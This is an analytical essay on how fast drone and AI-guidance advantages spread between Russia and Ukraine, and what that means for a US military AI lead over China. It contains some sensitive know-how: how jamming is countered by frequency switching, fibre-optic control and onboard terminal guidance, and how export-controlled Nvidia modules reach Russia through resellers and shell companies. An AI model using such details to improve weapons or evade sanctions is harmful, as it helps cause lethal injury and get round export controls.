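# What Ukraine's drone war suggests about how quickly military advantages from AI spread

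## Military offsets, the spread of weapons, and the drone war in Ukraine

Small, cheap drones now cause most of the casualties in the war Russia and Ukraine have fought since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Each side keeps introducing new drones, jamming methods and onboard software, which the other side usually copies or counters, often within months. Analysts in Washington and Europe study this record partly with the rivalry between the United States and China in mind. Since early in the Cold War, the US military has relied on better technology to make up for smaller numbers, and many American planners hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will provide the next such lead. Drone advantages in Ukraine rarely last more than a season or two, which raises the question of whether a lead in military AI over China would last much longer.

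### Three American offsets

An offset strategy uses a technological lead to make up for an opponent's larger numbers, for as long as the lead lasts. The United States has tried this three times. The first was early in the Cold War, when Soviet forces far outnumbered NATO's in Central Europe and American planners relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and had a comparable arsenal by the 1970s, which made the American threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons much less credible.

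From the 1970s the United States used its lead in semiconductors, computer networks and satellites to build precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft that radar struggles to detect, and the GPS navigation system. In the Second World War, knocking out one factory might take a dozen bombers, each dropping dozens of bombs. Later, a single aircraft could do it with a single precision-guided weapon. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) recounts that Soviet theorists wrote in the 1970s and 1980s about "reconnaissance-strike complexes", networks that join sensors to precision weapons, and expected early adopters to gain a more than tenfold advantage. The Soviet Union never built such a force, but the United States showed what one could do against Iraq in 1991, and again in 2003, when its troops took Baghdad in three weeks.

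Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, explained to Lindsay on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Are We Ready?* why the American lead in stealth lasted for decades. Both superpowers worked on stealth, and the United States made the breakthroughs. The technology was very expensive and complicated, and it had no commercial market. A country that wanted it therefore had to pay for all the research and production out of its own defence budget, and a latecomer could not buy the parts from a civilian industry.

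Precision guidance has spread much further than stealth, which few countries have mastered. It is about fifty years old, and cheap commercial electronics have made a simple form of it available to almost any state and some militias. For nearly two years the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired drones that Horowitz calls "flying lawnmowers", costing $20,000 to $50,000 each, at American ships in the Red Sea, and the US Navy shot them down with $2 million missiles. Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. The contrast with stealth suggests that the commercial market strongly affects how long a military lead lasts.

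In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched a third offset, based on robotics and AI. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, its intellectual foundation was a report on war "in the robotic age" by Robert Work and Shawn Brimley; Work then drove the strategy from inside the Pentagon. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, described the goal as "technological overmatches" against Russia and China, drawn from American science and high-tech industry. But rivals can also buy commercial technology, and a Chinese company, DJI, dominates the market for the small hobby drones that military ones are derived from. Paul Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) concludes that an offset will not work this time. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy institute, proposes one, but both use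 Ukraine as evidence.

### Diffusion and adoption

Diffusion is the spread of a military technology or method from its first user to others. Chen (2026), reviewing the scholarship in *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies*, notes that armies tend to imitate what has visibly worked for others. Adoption is more demanding because it means bringing a technology into a force at scale, with the training, units and methods that make it useful. Horowitz and Shira Pindyck divide military innovation into invention, incubation and implementation. A rival who buys or captures a new weapon skips most of the work of invention but still has to experiment and reorganise.

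Prussia defeated France in 1870 because it had worked out how to fight with railways, rifles and the telegraph, none of which it had invented. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States after it put the air force in charge of naval aviation and treated carriers as spotters for its battleships. How militaries use technology matters because the technology gap between enemies is often small. Scharre cites a study by Stephen Biddle, a scholar of land warfare, which found that the gap averaged less than three years in land wars from 1956 to 1992.

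Cheap drones are a current example of the difference between diffusion and adoption. The United States has all the technology they contain, but Replicator, a 2023 Pentagon programme that aimed to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly, produced only hundreds. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that by June 2026 manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones ordered under a newer scheme.

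A rival can also end an advantage without copying anything, by finding a countermeasure. Scharre (2015), in *Future of Warfare*, described to the US Senate a cycle of innovations, countermeasures and counter-countermeasures. The adaptation cycle is the time from one side's innovation to the other side's copy or countermeasure. It says how soon the enemy responds, though not how well the response works. For copies, four measures give a fuller picture of how far a technology has spread:

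- **First use by the rival:** the opponent uses the same technology or method in combat for the first time.
- **Use at scale:** the opponent makes and issues enough of it for ordinary units to rely on it.
- **Equal effect in battle:** the opponent gets comparable military results from it, which depends on tactics and organisation as well as on numbers.
- **Spread to third parties:** states or armed groups outside the original contest obtain it.

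The tank shows how much longer it can take to benefit from a weapon than to copy it. British tanks first went into action in September 1916, and a German tank followed eighteen months later, in March 1918. Germany built about twenty of its own model in that war and gained little from them. German armour did not match the best British results until 1939 and 1940, more than twenty years after the first German tank. By then Germany was pulling ahead of Britain. Chen describes how, in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, German forces that combined tanks with infantry and artillery destroyed British armoured brigades that lacked such support, although Britain had mechanised earlier and on a larger scale.

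### Drones, jamming and the front line

The most numerous weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera and usually crashes it into a target. Defense News (2025) put the price of a small drone at $500 and the price of a tank at $5 million. Soldiers use other drones to watch the battlefield and find targets.

One-way attack drones are large, fly a long distance and explode on their target. Iran developed the best-known model, the Shahed, and Russia now builds its own version, the Geran. Russia has launched waves of these drones at Ukraine since late 2022, partly to exhaust its air defences. Scharre puts the usual estimate of a Shahed's price at $35,000, though some recent estimates are as low as $7,000. Ukraine also makes long-range drones, some of which can fly about 600 miles (nearly 1,000 kilometres), and it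 hunts Gerans with interceptor drones that cost under $2,000 each. At sea, Ukrainian drone boats and anti-ship missiles together sank 13 Russian ships in two years.

Mid-range strikes are drone attacks on supplies, air defences and headquarters roughly 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front line. Ukraine greatly expanded these attacks in 2026. Its long-range attacks helped by forcing Russia to move air defences away from the front, as Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London explained in The Independent's *How Ukraine's new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026).

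Most of these machines depend on signals from outside. An FPV drone needs a radio link to carry the pilot's commands and the camera picture, and a long-range drone normally navigates by satellite. Electronic warfare disrupts those signals by jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns the radio link in noise, so the pilot loses sight and control of the drone. Spoofing feeds a receiver false coordinates and sends the aircraft off course. Both sides have therefore looked for drones that don't need these signals. Since 2024 some drones have trailed a fibre-optic cable that replaces the radio link, and others use onboard software to steer the last stretch of the flight. Jamming still mattered in the spring of 2026, when Ukraine considered Russian jamming stations worth attacking because destroying them let ordinary drones fly deeper. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore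 overstates the change when it says that the fibre-optic drone made the jamming race obsolete.

Along the front, drones dominate a zone about 15 to 25 kilometres deep. Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75 to 85 percent of the casualties there to drones. Troops move and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees, and Ukraine hangs nets over its main supply roads to catch incoming drones. Ground changes hands slowly. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calculated that Russian forces gained 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 and 2.9 a day in the first four months of 2026, excluding areas they had only infiltrated.

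### The scale of the war and where it stands

Ukraine made about four million drones in 2025, the great majority of them small FPV models. Figures for 2026 vary. In June, Horowitz and colleagues expected five to six million for the year. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke of ten million a year and a target of twenty million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). A late-November estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine Made 8–9 Million FPV Drones This Year* (2026) falls in between. Some of these numbers are rates of production and others are totals for the year, and Ukrainian officials who want foreign money for idle factories have a reason to round up. Output is clearly rising, though, and has probably about doubled for the year. In October, Powers (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense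 ministry* that the ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025.

Russia also uses FPV drones in very large numbers, but the best public figures are for its long-range attacks, which Ukraine counts as they arrive. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a German political foundation, reports that these peaked at 948 drones in 24 hours in April 2026. Russia launched a record 8,150 drones in May and 5,749 in June, and Ukraine stopped 92 percent of June's, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's drone barrages slowed in June. Its bombers are worn out*.

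Estimates of Russian production are harder to reconcile. Ukraine puts Russia's capacity at more than 36,000 Geran-type drones a year, according to *Russia Plans to Sharply Increase Strike Drone Production* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico investigation. But Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026, Katola reported in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). At May's pace, Russia would use nearly 98,000 drones in a year, so the larger number is plausible if it includes other types, such as cheap decoys. Ukraine was building about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

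In early December 2026 the front line is almost static, though Russia's air attacks continue on a huge scale. Russia has lost slightly more ground than it gained for six weeks running, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026). *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reported that Zelensky has said Ukraine is ready for a ceasefire along the current line, and that European, Ukrainian and American officials are preparing for peace talks with Russia.

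### The main readings

Scharre, a senior analyst at CNAS, argues that drones and AI spread too quickly for any country to keep them to itself, so the advantage goes to whoever adopts them first. In an essay summarised by Charter 97's *This Factor Has Become Crucial For WSU* (2026), Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who regularly visits the Ukrainian side of the front, describes a battlefield that changes every three to four months. Horowitz sees the arrival of precise mass as a change in the character of war, and expects armies that reorganise well to gain more from it than armies that merely invent. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, goes further and calls it a new revolution in military affairs, in which rapid adaptation is a core military skill.

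Others doubt that the new technology is this decisive. Two US Air Force majors, Adam Satterfield and Christopher Grimm, argue in *No, AI will not win the next war* (The Hill) that both sides in Ukraine have used AI heavily and still ended up in a war of attrition, where industrial capacity and the willingness to bear losses matter more. Bronk warns in *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* (RUSI) that relying too heavily on drones has caused Ukraine serious problems and that Western forces should not do the same.

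## The case that new advantages are matched within months

### Scharre's argument about drones

Scharre's argument in Foreign Affairs in June 2026 starts with the commercial origins of small drones, whose motors, cameras and batteries are still sold openly. Scharre notes that the cheap models need no special technology. A government that builds them has no secret to protect, unlike the United States with stealth.

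He infers that no country can keep its rivals from fielding drones in large numbers. Iran has been under Western sanctions for decades, yet it became a major producer of cheap drones and supplied thousands of them to Russia, which then built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs. Export controls on drones would have even less effect on China, whose own industry dominates the hobby market.

Scharre also argues that the United States has no lead in drones. The US Army was buying 50,000 drones, about one for every eighty that Ukraine made in a year. The American military avoids Chinese drones for security reasons, so it pays far more for American ones, which often contain Chinese parts anyway. After decades of making small numbers of very expensive weapons, the American defence industry is also bad at building cheaply and expanding quickly. Scharre sees no way for the United States to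 gain a lead and concludes that a third offset "will not work".

Scharre's claims about technology are harder to dispute than his claim about production, because more money could raise American output. The Pentagon has committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. Scharre thinks the United States, with 140 times Ukraine's GDP, should be able to come close to Ukraine's output. That would let it catch up with Ukraine and Russia, but would hardly put it ahead of China.

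### How long a cycle lasts

In *The Next Russia Threat* (Foreign Affairs), Kofman (2026) estimates that an adaptation cycle in Ukraine, in which one side replicates the other's tactics or technology, typically takes three to four months. He considers Russia slower than Ukraine at inventing new tactics but good at spreading a solution across a large force. He also quotes the Russia analyst Dara Massicot, who found that by early 2023 Moscow had built a system for collecting lessons from the front and passing them to factories, universities and military units.

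Other estimates range from a week or two to six months. In *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Nick Reynolds of RUSI describes a six-week learning cycle. In a panel discussion recorded in CSIS's *Conflict in Focus* (2025), the defence analyst Phillip Karber said the drone competition underwent a major change every six months, while Kateryna Bondar said software could change within a week or two. The journalist David Axe estimates that tactics and technology in Ukraine evolve twelve times faster than the US Army's three- or four-year development cycle, which again works out at three to four months.

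These people are probably timing different things. A programmer can send out a software change in days. A jammer for a new frequency takes longer because someone has to build it and get it to the troops. A new type of drone also needs a production line and trained crews.

### How jamming drives the cycle

Electronic warfare does much to determine how long a drone advantage lasts. A batch of drones reaches the front with radios that use a particular frequency band. The enemy identifies the band by listening for the signals or taking apart a crashed drone, then sets its jammers to cover it. More drones then lose contact with their pilots before they reach a target. The drone units switch to another band, either with new radios from the manufacturer or with changes they make in their own workshops. Losses fall until the enemy finds and jams the new band, and the units have to switch again.

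Neither army can end the contest by jamming every frequency all the time. A jammer that spreads its power over more frequencies is weaker on each of them, and it may also block its own side's radios.

Drones with fixed settings do badly under these conditions. Luke Slivinski, a US Coast Guard captain, told the CSIS audience that many drones donors brought to Ukraine early in the war failed because they were designed for uncontested skies. American companies had to send engineers to the front to keep up with Russian jamming. Ukrainian units do much of this work themselves. According to Zagorodnyuk, drone operators in most units help modify their own aircraft, and units keep repair shops and stocks of components.

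An army can also accept losing drones to jamming. Stacie Pettyjohn found in CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) that both sides preferred to buy more cheap drones rather than protect each one against jamming, which would have raised the price considerably.

The more radical answer to jamming is to stop depending on radio, by using either a fibre-optic cable or onboard steering software, known as terminal guidance. Jamming also affects other weapons. According to CSIS, Ukraine can now disrupt the satellite navigation of Russian glide bombs and send them up to a kilometre off course.

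### What each side copied or countered

Ukraine was first to use FPV drones as weapons, with soldiers and volunteers turning racing drones into cheap guided bombs. By the summer of 2023, Russia was using its own FPV drones against Ukraine's counteroffensive, according to CNAS.

Russia began using fibre-optic drones in 2024, before Ukraine did. It controlled them by cable to get around Ukrainian jamming, which had become a serious problem for its pilots. The cable limits a drone's range, which CSIS put at up to 10 kilometres in 2025. *Insights for Future Conflicts from the Russia-Ukraine War* (Auchenbach, Lewis and Packard, 2025), a report by military fellows at CSIS, noted that Ukraine quickly adopted the idea and then improved on it. The report came out in May 2025, so Ukraine needed at most sixteen months. Russia may still be ahead in numbers, since Zagorodnyuk described it in April 2026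 as especially active in this field.

The two armies have also copied each other's organisation. In 2024 Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces, the world's first separate military branch for drones. By June 2026 Russia had a branch of the same name, which Kofman says follows Ukraine's example. Kofman said on the War on the Rocks podcast in April 2026 (transcribed by the Ukrainian site Hvylya) that Russia had also produced its own version of Ukraine's "line of drones", an initiative that relies on drone units to hold a deep strip along the front.

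From the summer of 2022, HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher that fires satellite-guided rockets, let Ukraine hit ammunition depots and headquarters well behind the front. Russia responded by dispersing its supplies and command posts, so that each rocket destroyed less. Kofman judges that Ukraine has already gained much of the shock value such weapons offer. The advantage shrank even though HIMARS is a specialised military system that Russia could not buy from a civilian supplier. Dispersal has also made it harder for Russia to supply its troops, because scattered depots require more trucks and more time.

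| Innovation | First user | Response | Time to respond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New radio frequencies and jammers | Both sides | The other side changes frequencies or jammers | About six weeks | CSIS |
| FPV attack drones | Ukraine | Russia used its own by summer 2023 | Less than 18 months | CNAS |
| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, 2024 | Ukraine copied and improved them by May 2025 | 16 months at most | Auchenbach and colleagues |
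| "Line of drones" | Ukraine | Russia built its own version during 2025 | Probably under a year | Hvylya |
| Separate drone branch | Ukraine, 2024 | Russia had one by June 2026 | About two years at most | Kofman |
| HIMARS strikes on depots and headquarters | Ukraine, 2022 | Russia dispersed its supplies and command posts | Gradual | Kofman |

Only the jamming contest clearly runs as fast as Kofman's three to four months. Most of the other intervals are upper limits, because analysts usually record a copy some time after it first appears, so the real delays may have been much shorter. Still, the dates suggest that technical fixes take weeks or months, while new military branches and supply systems can take a year or more.

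### Ukraine's lost lead in 2025

In the same podcast episode with Evans, *Update from the Battlefield* (2026), Kofman describes the whole contest in 2025 near the front, where drones decide who can hold ground. Ukraine began the year with big advantages there. Russia then got better at using its drones, set up its own line of drones and fielded far more of them. By December the two sides were at what Kofman calls relative parity.

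Armies need many drones because drones often miss. In the Hvylya transcript, Kofman estimates that Ukraine uses perhaps 6,000 to 8,000 FPV drones a day. It may take 15 or more drones to stop a well-protected armoured vehicle, and often 30 or more to stop a tank. An army that copies a good drone design therefore gains little until it has the factories, crews and command systems to use thousands of them. Russia's ability to spread solutions across a large force helped it most here.

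Russia took most of a year to catch up, several times longer than the typical cycle for a single innovation. A country can lose each advantage within months and still stay ahead overall if it keeps finding new ones. Ukraine seems to have done this until Russia caught up in numbers.

Parity in drones did not bring Russia a breakthrough. Its assault troops often had only two weeks of training and advanced alone or in pairs, which let them slip between Ukrainian positions but not break through in large numbers. Kofman thought Ukraine was doing better than expected by the spring of 2026, partly because it was improving at hitting targets farther behind the front.

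### Commercial parts and shared lessons

Both sides depend on Chinese industry. Zagorodnyuk notes that Ukraine's early drones were often converted Chinese models. Russia needs Chinese electronics for its long-range drones, and *Drone Saturation* (Jensen and Atalan, 2025) called for the West to disrupt that supply. Because the parts are commercial, civilians can do much of the work. CNAS described volunteer networks on both sides that bought, modified and built drones, worked out how best to use them and set up training courses. Russian troops took up commercial drones quickly even though their defence ministry was reluctant to adopt private-sector technology.

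The Shahed drone has spread from Iran, a sanctioned state, to Russia, a major power. Russia's own version has better navigation and carries a heavier payload. Kofman reports that Russia made more than 70,000 large one-way attack drones in 2025. Iran has also used the weapon on a large scale, launching over 4,400 drones at countries in the region during its 39-day war with the United States in 2026, according to Foreign Affairs. Methods of defence are spreading too. Ukraine has sent air defence teams to Gulf states that faced Iranian attacks, and hopes for money and weapons in return.

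Governments also pass on what they learn. The US intelligence community's March 2025 assessment, quoted in SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025), described rapidly growing cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Massicot found that Russia shares its combat experience with the other three, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia adapts military strategy, posing new challenges for Ukraine and Western allies*. Russia and China also share commercial satellite images, according to Auchenbach and colleagues.

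It is harder to tell how much the recipients learn. North Korean soldiers fought alongside Russian forces but still advanced in large formations that drones could easily spot and destroy. Ukrainian Colonel Roman Kostenko said in the CSIS discussion that the Russians knew about the problem but for some reason did not train the North Koreans out of it. China may not absorb the war's methods from Russian reports if even an ally at the same front can miss such a basic lesson.

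### Evolution or revolution

In February 2024 Pettyjohn concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield gradually, without revolutionizing warfare. People still piloted most of them, few belonged to broad networks, and small drones could not match artillery's firepower. She also gave rapid copying as one reason drones had brought neither side a decisive edge. Her judgment on artillery described the war up to 2023. Drones have since overtaken artillery, and Zagorodnyuk credits Ukraine's drone units, which make up about 20 percent of its personnel, with more than 80 percent of enemy losses.

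Zagorodnyuk bases his case for a revolution in military affairs on changes in how armies have to fight. He defines such a revolution as a structural shift in which new technology produces new operating concepts and forces lasting changes in military organisation. Drones over Ukraine find and strike large formations before they can concentrate, so attackers move in small groups. An air force that controls the sky at high altitude may still fail to stop thousands of small drones below it. Western armies' plans assume air superiority and fast manoeuvre, and Zagorodnyuk believes both assumptions are failing. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons are still immature.

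Quinton Packard, a US Navy captain, applies a stricter test in the CSIS fellows' report by Auchenbach and colleagues. He argues that, under an offset strategy, an advance is revolutionary only if it gives a significant advantage for a long period. He calls drones evolutionary because each improvement in Ukraine gave an advantage for only days or even hours before the opponent adapted. Those figures look too low, since the same report describes Russia taking weeks to adapt, and Ukraine kept its overall lead in drones for much of 2025. But Packard's standard is the right one for judging an offset.

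Zagorodnyuk's definition of a revolution does not require anyone to keep a lead. Firearms, one of his historical examples, transformed warfare across Europe because so many armies adopted them. He and Pettyjohn can therefore agree that drone innovations spread quickly and still disagree about whether they amount to a revolution. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls drone swarms a tactical revolution but doubts that aerial drones will dominate for long, because countermeasures develop so quickly. If Zagorodnyuk is right, the United States has to reorganise its forces to avoid falling behind, but it gains no lasting lead over China if China does the same.

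### Cases that did not spread

Analysts may have noticed these innovations because they spread. A list of weapons that both sides now use leaves out any advantage that one side kept, so it makes diffusion look fast.

Pettyjohn's study is a partial check on this bias, because she compared the two armies across military, commercial and kamikaze drones whether or not one had caught up with the other. Russia had quickly copied Ukraine's commercial and home-made drones, but Ukraine had not fully succeeded in matching Russia's military drones, which depend on specialised technology. Russia had so many Orlan-10 and ZALA surveillance drones that Ukrainian troops sometimes did not bother to shoot them down, because they knew replacements would follow. CNAS thought Ukraine's investment might eventually close this gap. Kofman's finding of parity in 2025 also avoids the bias, because he was judging the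 whole contest near the front.

The war has produced other advantages that lasted longer. Packard told the CSIS audience that Ukraine had sunk or disabled 40 percent of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and driven its headquarters from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, about 200 miles to the east. More than three years into the war, Russia had not regained its position. Pettyjohn said in the same discussion that drone boats work especially well at short range in confined waters, and she expected them to be less effective over longer distances.

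Russia has a lasting advantage of its own in ballistic missiles. Ukraine has learned to shoot down most attack drones cheaply, but in the Hvylya transcript Kofman sees no easily made $10,000 weapon that could stop an Iskander-M missile. Ukraine depends instead on scarce American interceptors. Scharre's argument is about cheap drones built from commercial parts, and the record supports him best there. Where an advantage depends on specialised technology or favourable geography, the enemy has often needed years to match it, if it has matched it at all.

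## AI guidance for the last stretch of flight, and how fast it spread

Pilots still steer most of the drones in this war by hand, so most of the copying described so far involved no AI. The main exception is terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a target a person has chosen. Both armies use it in combat, which makes it the war's most direct test of whether an advantage from AI spreads.

### How terminal guidance works

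The last few hundred metres are the hardest part of an FPV pilot's job. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within about 200 to 300 metres. A descending drone may also lose its signal behind a hill or building. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS paper for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that even over a good link, the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In two seconds, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves more than 20 metres.

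The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module called TFL-1 that takes over at this point. It has a camera and a small computer board, costs about $50 to $100 and fits the most common FPV models. The pilot flies toward the target, finds it in the video and flips a switch, and the software flies the drone for about the last 500 metres. One algorithm tracks the target while another steers, and a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) keeps refining the target's outline. All of this runs on the drone, so the attack continues if jamming cuts the link. At 500 metres, the pilot can also lock on before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer.

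The company demonstrated the system for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick, and the unarmed drone flew itself to the car.

Another widely used system, VGI-9, can also hold a drone's altitude, speed and direction when jamming interrupts the link mid-flight, so the drone can cross a jammed zone. The drone will usually reach a tank, but the system is imprecise and the drone may miss the thinly armoured part, so it may disable the tank without destroying it.

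### Other kinds of drone autonomy

Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for several different abilities. One is navigation without GPS, which gets a drone to the target area, typically by comparing its camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. Some Ukrainian long-range drones use it to follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. When CSIS studied the Lyutyi, one of the most successful of these drones, a person still steered most of its final approach, the part of the flight that TFL-1 automates.

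Some newer drones choose their own targets, but with TFL-1 the pilot chooses and the software only carries out that choice. In a swarm, drones would also share information and divide the work among themselves. Ukraine had tried this only in small experiments at the time of Bondar's study.

### What a better final approach is worth

An example with invented success rates shows why armies want this software. Suppose half of all FPV drones get close enough to lock on to a target, and pilots steering by hand hit with 30 percent of those. Then 15 drones in 100 hit, and the army needs about seven drones per hit. If software raises the success rate of the final approach to 90 percent, 45 in 100 hit, and the army needs just over two. At $500 a drone and $100 a module, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $1,300. But the software doesn't help drones that never get close, so even if every final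 approach succeeded, the army would need two drones per hit.

The best-known real figures are more favourable. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but CSIS did not count launches and hits itself.

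Frontline operators also told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without AI guidance, so the software probably helps beginners most. They can learn to use it in a day or less.

The CSIS success rate of 70 to 80 percent probably reflects favourable conditions, since at least that share of drones must get close enough to lock on. This is plausible when the main obstacle is a small jammer beside the target, but less so when interceptors, nets or mechanical faults stop many drones on the way. Kofman's figure of 15 or more drones per well-protected armoured vehicle also suggests a lower rate, though stopping a vehicle is harder than hitting it.

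Most of the other figures come from people with something to sell or a war to win:

- **The Fourth Law's tests:** TFL-1 hit its target in all ten trial launches, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. These were tests, and a system with a true hit rate of 75 percent would manage ten out of ten about once in 18 tries.
- **An American manufacturer:** The president of Shield AI told Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using its software hit at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts.
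- **Russia:** By mid-2024 Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent for its Lancet attack drone, a figure that Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, uses as evidence of Russian progress.
- **A Ukrainian commander:** Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose 58th Brigade has used TFL-1 since March 2025, called it "a truly effective system" but gave no numbers. His statement appears in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, an article about the company's investors.

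None of these figures comes from an independent count. Soldiers and manufacturers broadly agree that terminal guidance helps, and both armies keep acquiring it, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

### Ukrainian and Russian systems

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. By early 2025 its forces were using the Bumblebee, a terminal-guidance drone funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring, according to Ruzic. The Fourth Law announced mass production of its TFL-1 targeting module in July 2025 (Anisimova, 2025, *Ukrainian company TFL launches mass production of FPV drone targeting system TFL-1*). In April 2026 Ukraine approved another drone that carries the module, which made large orders possible (Smith,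 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*). By October dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's own TFL-1 drone.

Russia's best-known counterpart is the Lancet, which costs roughly $30,000 to $50,000. One operator said he could switch on a feature called "Ira" that takes over the final approach. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traced the name to software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, uses on civilian drones to inspect energy facilities and find fires. The Lancet may be less automated than advertised. Ukrainian specialists who examined video of one attack on a drone boat thought a person was steering the Lancet to the end.

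The Molniya is a much cheaper drone. Volunteers designed it in garages, using foam and plywood, and the first reports of its use in battle date from May 2024. The Russian government then paid for mass production. Once an operator locks onto a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it. By 2026 every mass-produced version had this feature. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets.

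Russia has also tried to build drones that choose targets without a person. In June 2025, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* reported that the V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. V2Us recovered that summer still had mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no communications equipment. CSIS concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. A version of the Shahed with AI targeting, the MS001, also appeared in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

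On 6 July 2026 an experimental Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts believe it was autonomous because the Molniyas in the attack had cameras but no antennas and none was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Investigators also read unencrypted code from an onboard computer that listed the types of object the software could attack. An operator had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to pick out propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea.

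The two sides seem to have developed terminal guidance at roughly the same time and from similar parts, and these dates don't clearly show that either copied the other. That also weakens one argument for a lasting Ukrainian lead. Bondar expected encryption to slow Russia down, because Russian engineers can copy captured hardware within weeks but can't easily read protected software. Encryption protects a company's own code, but a rival can write an equivalent program without seeing that code. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition network, and Ukrainian companies also build on open-source software.

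### Nvidia chips and sanctions

Investigators have found the Jetson Orin in Russia's V2U, MS001 and experimental Molniya drones. It is a small computer for robots and cameras that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported one in a new Russian cruise missile. The computer's markings showed that Nvidia's manufacturer had made it in March 2025, long after Western governments restricted such exports.

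Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia, but acknowledges that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each one. According to TechSpot, smugglers relabel Nvidia products as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey. American investigators estimated that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia this way in 2023.

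Russian drones depend on American technology from many companies besides Nvidia. CSIS examined records of 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had supplied 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of the total. China matters more as a transit route, since Ukraine says about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through it.

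Drones on the Ukrainian side also use the Jetson family, including the German-designed Vector reconnaissance aircraft. So do Western companies such as Helsing and Skydio, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. Both armies therefore fly drones that use an American company's computers, and sanctions have so far made these harder for Russia to get without cutting off the supply.

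### How far Russia has caught up

Russia had begun using terminal guidance by about 2024, and it has put a simple form of it on thousands of Molniya drones. But 2,200 launches a month is only about a third of the number of FPV drones that Kofman estimates Ukraine uses in a day, and pilots steer most of those all the way to the target. Ukraine has published no total for its guided drones. The Fourth Law says it designed TFL-1 for production of hundreds of thousands a month, but that is a goal, not a record of output. Russia may have matched Ukraine in the number of guided drones, but terminal guidance is still far from universal in either army.

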